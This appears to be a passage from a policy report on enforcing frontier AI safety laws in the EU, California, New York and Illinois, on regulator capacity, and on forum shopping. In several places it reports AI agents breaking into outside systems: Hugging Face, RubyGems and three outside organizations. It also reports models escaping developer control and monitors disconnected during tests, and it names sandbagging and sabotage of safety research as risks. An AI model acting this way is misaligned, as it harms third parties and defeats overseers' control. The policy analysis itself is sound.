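A developer might promise in its framework to test each model for pathogen-related skills before release, then skip the test. An authority that receives only a summary may never notice. An authority with the full records still needs someone who can tell a serious biology test from a token one. If it can fine the company but not order a change, the untested model may stay on sale after the company has paid the fine.

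### Powers on paper

| Regulator | See the facts | Judge them | Order a change | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Own evaluators and outside experts | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Can read the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test models | No | No |
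| California's attorney general | Can subpoena a company | Can hire experts for a case | Only through a court | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Receives reports and can make rules that require more | Staff paid from developers' fees | Mainly on reporting and publication | Leaves penalties to the attorney general |
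| Illinois's agencies, from January 2027 | Receive reports, and audit reports from 2028 | Rely largely on private auditors | No general power | Leave penalties to the attorney general |
| Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Sees what companies agree to show | Tests models | No | No |

Only the AI Office has all four powers. In California, the agency that reads the incident reports cannot sue. The attorney general can sue but has to find out about breaches in some other way. Illinois partly avoids this problem by also sending incident reports to its attorney general.

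The EU's maximum penalty is also much larger than California's. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. California could count several violations in one case, but it would need 300 at the maximum penalty to match the EU figure.

### How many people can judge a model

The AI Office has few people who can evaluate a model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

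Outside counts of models above the EU's compute threshold range from 18 to 30 or more, so 36 evaluators means at most two per model. If the number of models passes 100 by the end of 2028, as the Centre for the Governance of AI projects, each evaluator would have about three models. A proper evaluation also takes a team several weeks. The Office therefore has to choose a few developers' tests to repeat.

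The AI Office has outside help. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, has 60 members with experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A third of the members can together ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

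The Commission will need time to impose a fine even when the evidence is good. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it must first open proceedings, give the company access to the file and let it answer the preliminary findings.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*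 reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission sends a second request and can then fine the company for failing to reply.

The requests followed two incidents that developers had failed to contain. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

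In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there was no public sign that it had done so or had fined a frontier developer. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of visible action is only weak evidence so far about the Commission's willingness to punish.

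There is more reason to worry about whether the AI Office learns of incidents. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents were only seeking internet access for harmless tasks and public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no incident report with the AI Office and that independent researchers made the episode public in September.

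OpenAI did report the Hugging Face hack. Euractiv infers that the company may read the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly, and notes that the Act leaves unclear how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decide in practice what to report and when. The Office can demand almost any document, but it first has to know that there is something to ask about.

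### Whether the AI Act reaches models in testing

Both companies' models caused these incidents during tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no power over testing because the AI Act exempts research. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation", which focuses on the moment when a company places something on the market. The Commission replies that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

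The Commission's reading fits the risk better, because a model can escape before anyone sells it. But even if a court agreed, the AI Office's strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, would be of little use against a model that was never on it. The Office would have to require the company to change how it tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problem.

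### California's record

The first public allegation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, The Midas Project, in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

When a model reaches "high" cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards against misalignment, such as the model hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on the model of that name, says the company treated the model as high-risk because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. SB 53 prohibits OpenAI from breaking its own framework, and the Midas Project said the company did so by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards.

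OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The company said the extra safeguards are necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurs together with an ability to act autonomously over long periods, as it had stated in the safety report that accompanied the model.

Neither side's reading is obviously right, and SB 53 provides no quick way to settle the dispute. The company wrote the rule and published its explanation of it on the day it released the model. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the original text meant something stricter. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including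 one on loss of control. It is much easier to check whether a document is on a website than to determine what an ambiguous sentence requires. Neither allegation had led to a reported penalty under SB 53 by early December.

State officials have moved faster under other laws. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, warning that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They relied on information that was already public, including press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

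California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

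A state can sue for deception or public nuisance without a frontier AI law. These claims may also suit a hack of a software platform better than SB 53 does, because such a hack rarely causes the death or injury that makes a loss of control reportable under that law. In a nuisance case, a court can also order the defendant to stop or repair the harm, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. But a nuisance case can take years and requires proof of harm, while failing to file a required report violates SB 53 whether or not the state can prove harm.

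### How xAI complies while saying little

Some companies give a regulator little to enforce. xAI meets the disclosure duty in California's SB 53 with a brief, general description of its practices, which Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls a "barebones framework" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He sees no realistic way under SB 53 to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors.

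SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum quality. A company can address two of them by writing that it tests models for dangerous biological capabilities and applies suitable safeguards. An official who reads this doesn't learn which tests the company runs or what result would delay a release, and the company has promised almost nothing that it could break. OpenAI faced the February allegation because its framework was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what it did, so it took a greater legal risk than a company with a vague framework.

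New York's office could narrow this gap, because the RAISE Act requires detail and the office can add reporting rules. The EU can already ask xAI for a fuller framework, because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires one. Californians may never see that version.

### The argument that states lack capacity

Bullock's article is mainly about a draft federal bill, but it contains the best-developed case against relying on states for enforcement. He supports the aims of the state laws and calls the Illinois audit provisions well designed, but he has doubts about who will carry them out.

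Bullock thinks phrases in the Illinois act such as "demonstrated competence" and "generally accepted auditing standards" are too vague to guarantee a working audit system. A regulator would normally make rules on what a competent auditor must know, how deep an audit must go and when an auditor should lose the right to practise, but the act gives no agency explicit power to do so. Bullock also doubts that Illinois could supervise a technically complex audit program for companies based elsewhere. He thinks New York's rulemaking power may run into practical and constitutional limits when a financial regulator applies it to Californian software companies. He argues that federal agencies have far more staff and decades of experience with complex rules.

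Bullock also argues that auditors will compete to give developers the least trouble, because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. If three audit firms served six large developers, and one firm reported that a developer's safety committee had no real power to delay a release, the developer could hire one of the other two firms the next year. The strict auditor would then lose a large part of its income. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings does not remove this incentive, because the reward for leniency is next year's contract. He expects that only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage companies from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor.

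This seems right about where the pressure will push, though perhaps too pessimistic about how far. Researchers could notice from the published summaries that an auditor never finds any problems. An auditor that passed a company shortly before a public failure would also have trouble attracting clients who want their audits to be believed. But such failures may be rare, and a lenient auditor is paid every year. A stronger solution would be for the state to license auditors, or to assign them and pay them from a common fund, but Illinois would need a new law for that. The draft federal bill would have CAISI license auditors and would authorize $100 million a year for it.

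### The case for several regulators

Extra staff lead to more enforcement only if the regulator wants to enforce its rules. Bullock acknowledges this problem. The federal framework he prefers would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If one federal body had sole responsibility and its leaders lost interest, no one else could enforce the rules.

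A developer with several regulators has to satisfy all of them, which also makes capture harder. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it supervises, for example because its officials hope to work there later. Winning over one agency in Washington would be easier than winning over three state attorneys general and the European Commission at the same time. Events in 2026 support this to some extent. Within four months of the Hugging Face hack, California had sued and the AI Office had made formal requests. By then, three states had enacted frontier laws and Congress had enacted none.

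But extra regulators mainly add willingness to enforce the rules, and much less expertise. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August worked from public facts, and more signatories would not have given them anyone able to test the model. If a dangerous ability leaves no visible trace, several legal offices may be no more likely to notice it than one. Bullock is therefore most convincing on judging the facts, and his critics are most convincing on acting once the facts are known.

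Regulators could combine the two strengths if the better-equipped authorities shared their findings. If the AI Office found that a developer had skipped a promised test and told California, the state could start a case within days. But much of what the Office collects is confidential, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires it to share its findings with a US state.

### What Washington has done without a statute

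The federal executive has greater technical resources than any other American authority. In 2026, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive hacking skills before release. Few organizations could judge those skills better, but the program covers only one kind of risk, and developers can legally decline to take part.

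The administration went much further on 12 June 2026, when it issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable model because of concerns about the model's hacking skills. According to Bullock, in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. No state law gives an agency the power to issue such an order.

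The order shows that the federal government can stop a model almost overnight, but it is a poor substitute for enforceable duties. Bullock describes a government that was caught by surprise and improvised, using powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. Other developers could not learn from the order which tests or safeguards would protect them from a similar one. Such an order also depends on how officials view national security at the time, so the public cannot be sure they would act on a different danger, such as a model that deceives its own developer.

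The administration's next step was milder, a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. Companies were starting to adopt it by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. That same week, news reports said that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. No agency can fine a company merely for leaving a voluntary framework. But if a company falsely tells customers that it follows the framework, the Commission or a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive, as California has done with OpenAI's earlier statements about safety.

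## Whether strict jurisdictions raise standards elsewhere

Someone who lives in Texas has no state frontier AI law to rely on, and the federal framework is voluntary. Strict rules in the EU, California or Illinois could still protect that person if developers apply them everywhere or other governments copy them.

### The California and Brussels effects

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel used the term **California effect** to describe how strict consumer and environmental rules in a large market can spread beyond it. Companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet its standards, and often found it cheaper to make all their products to those standards than to run two production lines. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract business.

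The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a later article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), she distinguishes two forms. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow an EU rule worldwide although no other government requires it. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemicals rules, wherever they were sold. In the de jure effect, other governments put the EU's rule into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already bears the cost of a strict rule has a reason to want its local competitors to bear it too.

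Bradford's argument for the de facto effect has five premises:

1. The jurisdiction has a market that companies cannot afford to leave.
2. It has the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other jurisdictions do.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Splitting the product or conduct by market is impossible, or costs more than following the strict rule everywhere.

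If all five hold, companies adopt the strict rule worldwide without any treaty or foreign law.

### How well the premises fit frontier models

The size of a market matters only to companies that sell there. Bradford notes that EU rules on recyclable car parts hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers made. The large American AI developers are like the Japanese carmakers, since they have customers throughout the EU and the United States. A Chinese developer that earned nearly all its revenue at home would have much less reason to adjust.

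Enforcement is a weaker point, especially for the states. Bradford stresses the power to shut a company out of the market. The AI Office can shut models out of the EU market, but it has few people to evaluate them. The state laws rely mainly on penalties that a large developer can easily afford.

No regime has the strictest rules on every point. Under Bradford's theory, a company that cannot separate its markets may therefore follow the strictest part of each law, and so meet a higher standard than any single regulator set. For example, a frontier developer could write a framework with the EU's risk tiers, publish it as California requires, and have an auditor check it for Illinois. The possibility of a higher combined standard is one of the better arguments for a layered regime.

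Developers gain little by moving away, because the laws apply to models offered in the jurisdiction, wherever the developer is based. Research is easier to move than sales. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, warned that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act regulated it whether or not a product reached the market. The Commission's view that the Act's duties begin with the main training run comes somewhat closer to regulating research in this way. But a developer that trained its model elsewhere would still have those duties if it sold the model in the EU.

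### Which parts of a model a developer can split

The fifth premise is the hardest to judge, because the cost of splitting a frontier model into versions for different markets depends on when the versions separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call this point a "fork" and argue that an early fork costs much more than a late one. A developer that changes the training data for one market must pay for a second training run, while a late fork can be a software setting. Tesla, for example, complied with European driver-assistance rules by limiting Autopilot through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

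| What a rule makes the developer do | Can the developer limit it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | Not really, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Protect the weights against theft | Not if the same weights serve every market |
| Train the finished model to refuse certain requests | Yes, but it then has to maintain two versions |
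| Filter requests, switch off a feature or delay a release | Yes, cheaply |
| Report incidents to an authority | Yes |

Testing and security are central to the frontier laws, so people outside the EU and the three states should get much of the benefit. Mitigation is less certain to spread. If tests done for the AI Office showed that a model gives a novice real help making a pathogen, the developer could add a filter for users in Europe and sell the model without it in Brazil. Because a pathogen made in Brazil could reach Europe, the Office would have good reason to ask about the Brazilian version, but it can withdraw a model only from the EU market.

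Running costs also affect whether developers extend a safeguard beyond the jurisdictions that require it. An automated filter costs little to extend to more users, but a safeguard that relies on staff costs more with every customer. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people. If a rule required staff to review suspicious conversations with a model, a developer might well do this only where the law required it.

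Companies also have commercial reasons to offer the same version of a product everywhere. Customers and employees may criticize a company that gives some countries a less safe version. In an industry with few firms, the main competitors can all adopt the same practice worldwide, so that none is at a disadvantage. Google and Facebook did this with the EU's code on illegal hate speech. A shared practice like this is fragile, though, because a developer that abandons it can attract customers who want fewer restrictions.

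### Signs that companies have changed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies' safety practices fell below the EU's Code. The practices often lacked measurable thresholds, independent oversight and clear triggers for mitigation. The law could therefore still raise standards.

By the following summer, as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published new or fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anyone in the world can read these documents. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, but the companies' models also became more capable in those months, which is another reason to update a framework. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so California's law is a more likely cause than the Code in its case.

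The index also found that the new frameworks "have weak teeth", because some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. So far the evidence for a de facto effect is mostly about publication, which takes little effort and is easy to observe. The GW Regulatory Studies Center predicts that the effect will go further, with many developers following the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. That may happen with the Illinois audit, because the decisions an auditor examines about a model also affect users elsewhere.

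### Three explanations for similar laws

Governments have also copied one another, most clearly when New York and Illinois adopted California's template. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's alignment with California a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. Large developers welcomed the similarity, as Bradford's theory would suggest. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's act and said it was good to have similar laws in two large state economies.

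It is less clear that the EU exported its rules to the states. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a return of the Brussels effect in California's new AI transparency laws, such as one that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. These laws are separate from the frontier law. Even for them, it is uncertain whether the EU influenced California or the reverse, because California passed a bot disclosure law in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

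In a CSIS report, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue against a Brussels effect for frontier AI rules. They point out that the first internationally influential document was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. US states adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark for their own. California was also not merely importing European rules, since its 2024 bill went further than anything the EU had considered, with a shutdown requirement and duties for companies that provide computing power.

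CSIS prefers a second explanation, that the same people worked on all these rules between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported California's 2024 bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another working group on the Code and a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the California bill. That report, by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists Bengio as a reviewer of its draft, as well as Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the Brussels effect. Many of the same campaign groups took part in both Europe and the US, some with money from the same philanthropists, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere.

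Shared authorship is a good explanation for why the same ideas came up in Brussels and Sacramento, but it doesn't explain why only some became law. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code kept a requirement for outside evaluators, with exceptions, while California's legislature removed its audit requirement. Because the experts were much the same, the difference must have another cause, such as the strength of industry opposition or the fact that the Code is voluntary.

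A third explanation is that legislators wrote into law what companies already did. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, several developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and twelve had published policies by December 2025. The New York and California legislatures both acknowledged in their findings that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the framework in the Code as similar to companies' existing policies.

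The Oxford Martin study of 2025 provides more direct evidence, because it found what CSIS calls "a great deal of alignment" between companies' frameworks and the Code. Such a comparison can show that companies and regulators address the same subjects, but not whether companies keep their promises. Some of the alignment may also reflect companies' influence on the Code, because they could read and comment on drafts while they revised their own policies.

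A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks on how much they commit companies to do. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, as the study acknowledges. The result is compatible with the Oxford comparison, since a framework can mention every subject in the Code and still commit a company to little on most of them.

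These explanations fit different parts of the rules. The idea of a safety framework seems to have come largely from the companies, although governments had already shaped it through the Seoul commitments. Shared experts and campaigners help explain how the idea reached both Brussels and the states. The three state laws match so closely because California's text spread to other states. In some places, such as measurable risk tiers, the Code requires more than the companies had promised, so there the law did not simply record existing practice.

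South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines features of the EU and American state rules. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk uses, but its implementing decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations, as in the American states. Developers above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The combination fits better with each legislature choosing from a shared set of ideas than with South Korea simply copying the EU or California.

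### Whether SB 53 set a low common standard

Copying a law raises standards only if it is stricter than what it replaces. Illinois had no frontier AI law before it adopted the template of California's SB 53, so its standards rose. But New York's legislature had already passed a bill stricter than SB 53. CSIS suggests that the final, mild version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York's act and the Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it.

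New York's case partly supports this. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the removal of the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk as perhaps the most significant change. But a comparison of the two versions shows that New York's law also gained several duties.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Weaker |
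| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Reportable in some cases | Not reportable | Weaker |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Loss of control as a separate category of catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Stricter |
| Transparency report with each new model | Not required | Required | Stricter |
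| Registration of large developers | Not required | Required | Stricter |

Three of the four stricter rules came from California's template, and New York added the registration requirement itself. On balance the act became weaker, because a power to stop a dangerous release matters more than another report about it. But the final act requires a more detailed framework than the original bill did, which gives the attorney general more promises to enforce.

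How much of the retreat SB 53 caused is also uncertain. Industry pressure had defeated a strict bill before SB 53 existed as a milder alternative. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against California's 2024 bill, and that eight of the state's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Hochul might have faced similar pressure without SB 53, and could have vetoed New York's bill or negotiated different cuts. SB 53 better explains the final content of New York's act than the decision to weaken it, since the act repeats much of SB 53's wording, including the parts that made New York's rules stricter.

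Illinois is the strongest evidence that a mild early law does not always prevent later states from adopting stricter rules. Its legislators were able to consult California's SB 53 and still added the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 53 may even have made the audit easier to add, because companies were already complying with most of what the Illinois bill required and had only a few additions left to oppose.

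The lock-in claim is more convincing for the release ban and the shutdown requirement, since even Illinois restored neither. Michigan's bill, which requires audits, is a useful next test. If legislators keep that requirement, other states could start copying the Illinois text instead of California's.

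## Forum shopping by AI developers

Strict rules protect people elsewhere only if developers stay within their reach. A developer that dislikes a rule may instead look for a place, a regulator or a level of government that asks less of it. Lawyers call this forum shopping, a term that first described plaintiffs who filed a case in whichever court seemed most likely to favor them. An AI developer could do it in five ways:

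- move its offices or computers out of a strict jurisdiction
- release a model in some markets and withhold it from others
- choose the EU country where it puts its European base or legal representative
- choose which voluntary code or testing agreement to sign
- ask a friendlier level of government to take over the subject

### Shopping, lobbying and planning

A company engages in forum shopping when it changes which rule or regulator it faces, instead of lobbying a legislature to change the rule. OpenAI was lobbying when it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Moving to Texas to escape the bill would have been forum shopping. The campaign for federal preemption combines the two, because companies lobby Congress to take authority over AI away from the states.

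Forum shopping is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business planning. A company may open its European headquarters in Dublin for the low taxes and English-speaking staff, and come under the Irish regulator as a result. A fair test is whether it would have chosen the same location if the rules were identical everywhere, but outsiders rarely have the evidence to apply this test.

Most forum shopping is legal. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision". In one hypothetical example, a company runs an AI system outside the EU, has an employee there read the output, and then claims that only a human decision reached Europe. They cite an estimate that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the development cost of some AI projects, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. But they found little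 documented avoision of the Act in 2025 and rely mostly on precedents from other industries, such as a carmaker importing vehicles as passenger cars and then removing the rear seats to reclassify them as trucks.

### Moving the company

Relocating helps a developer little when a law applies based on where its product is sold. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. California's law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has no territorial clause and places its duties on whoever trained the model. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) concludes that the California law may apply to conduct outside the state, while New York's covers only activity within it.

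New York's territorial clause is still broad. The text from the New York State Senate covers models that a company develops, operates or makes available in the state, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available there. The Illinois General Assembly's act uses similar territorial wording only for its registration duty.

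The table applies these clauses to a large frontier developer with all its staff and computers in Texas.

| Law | If it sells access to the model in the jurisdiction | If it uses the model only internally, in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered | Covered on the wording, though a court might disagree |
| New York, RAISE Act | Covered | Not covered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered | No duty to register; other duties unclear |
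| EU AI Act | Covered | Probably not covered |

The broad wording of California's SB 53 may conflict with the US Constitution, which limits how far one state can regulate conduct in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all the farms were in other states. That ruling supports applying SB 53 to a Texas developer that sells to Californians. It would offer much less support if the developer had no customers, staff or computers in California.

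Moving staff out of California could weaken one of a developer's duties under SB 53, even if the developer kept its Californian customers. The law's whistleblower protections are part of the state's Labor Code, which courts usually apply to people who work in California. A safety team that moved to Texas might lose these protections, though the company would still have to publish its safety framework and report incidents to California.

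Companies have warned that strict rules would drive people away. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this argument made no sense because the bill also applied to companies headquartered elsewhere.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of political resistance to the company's corporate restructuring, not because of SB 53. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had assured the state's attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

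Some technology companies leave California for political reasons. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, citing a California law on schools and pupils' gender identity. No frontier developer has publicly said that it left the state because of SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco.

A broader version of the warning concerns whole countries. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has argued that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development toward places with minimal oversight. The article criticizes the underlying assumption that safety oversight slows development so much that a country must give up oversight to compete. One document it cites is OpenAI's response to a British consultation on copyright. Moving might help a developer avoid copyright rules, since it is an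 open question, as Yew and colleagues point out, whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. The warning is less convincing for frontier safety duties, because most of them apply wherever a model's customers are.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer could also keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one. According to figures cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Even without outside users, such a model could be stolen or escape its developer's control.

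Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers this kind of use. Article 2 applies the Act to general-purpose models once a provider places them on the EU market, and excludes research and testing before that point. Under a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, the duties should also not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

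There are two counterarguments. First, the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Second, the same recital also treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive because a company that wants a model to do research has to connect it to tools, code and computers, which turns it into a system.

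Both arguments require some connection with the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the system. If the staff, the computers and all use of the system are in San Francisco, the Act probably does not apply. The Commission's view that the duties begin with the main training run is relevant only if the developer eventually offers the model in Europe.

California's law is much clearer than the EU's about internal use, because a large developer's framework and reporting duties cover it even if the developer never releases the model. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally would therefore avoid the EU's duties more easily than California's. New York and Illinois have copied California's duties, although New York's apply only if some of the development or use takes place in the state.

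### Withholding products from Europe

A company has no obligations to the AI Office for a model it does not offer in the EU. In May 2023, when the European Parliament was preparing duties for foundation models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

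Several companies have actually delayed or withheld AI products in Europe.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason the company or regulator gave | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, four months after the US | Ireland's regulator wanted more information on privacy | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Ireland's regulator had asked Meta to delay training on users' posts | Data protection |
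| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | Mainly data protection, according to press reports |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Reached iPhones in April 2025, about five months late | Duties to open its systems to competitors | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, over two months late | No specific rule | Unclear |

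None of these companies named the AI Act's duties on systemic risk as its reason. That is only weak evidence that the duties are harmless, because all five delays started before the duties began to apply in August 2025. But people who cite these cases against frontier safety rules are mostly citing the effects of privacy and competition law. Meta's and Google's products depended on personal data, and Apple's dispute was about competitors' access to the iPhone.

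A model may be missing from the European market for reasons other than strict EU rules. The clearest case of a government keeping frontier models from Europeans on safety grounds was the US government's June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. This was not forum shopping, because Anthropic did not choose it.

If a developer withheld a model with dangerous biological capabilities from Europe, the AI Office would lose its power to demand tests or safeguards, but Europeans could still be harmed if someone misused the model elsewhere.

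Meta's license for the withheld Llama models excludes companies based in the EU, but because the weights can be downloaded, the license cannot stop copies from circulating. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. That company then takes on the provider's duties, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

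### What happened when companies chose Ireland

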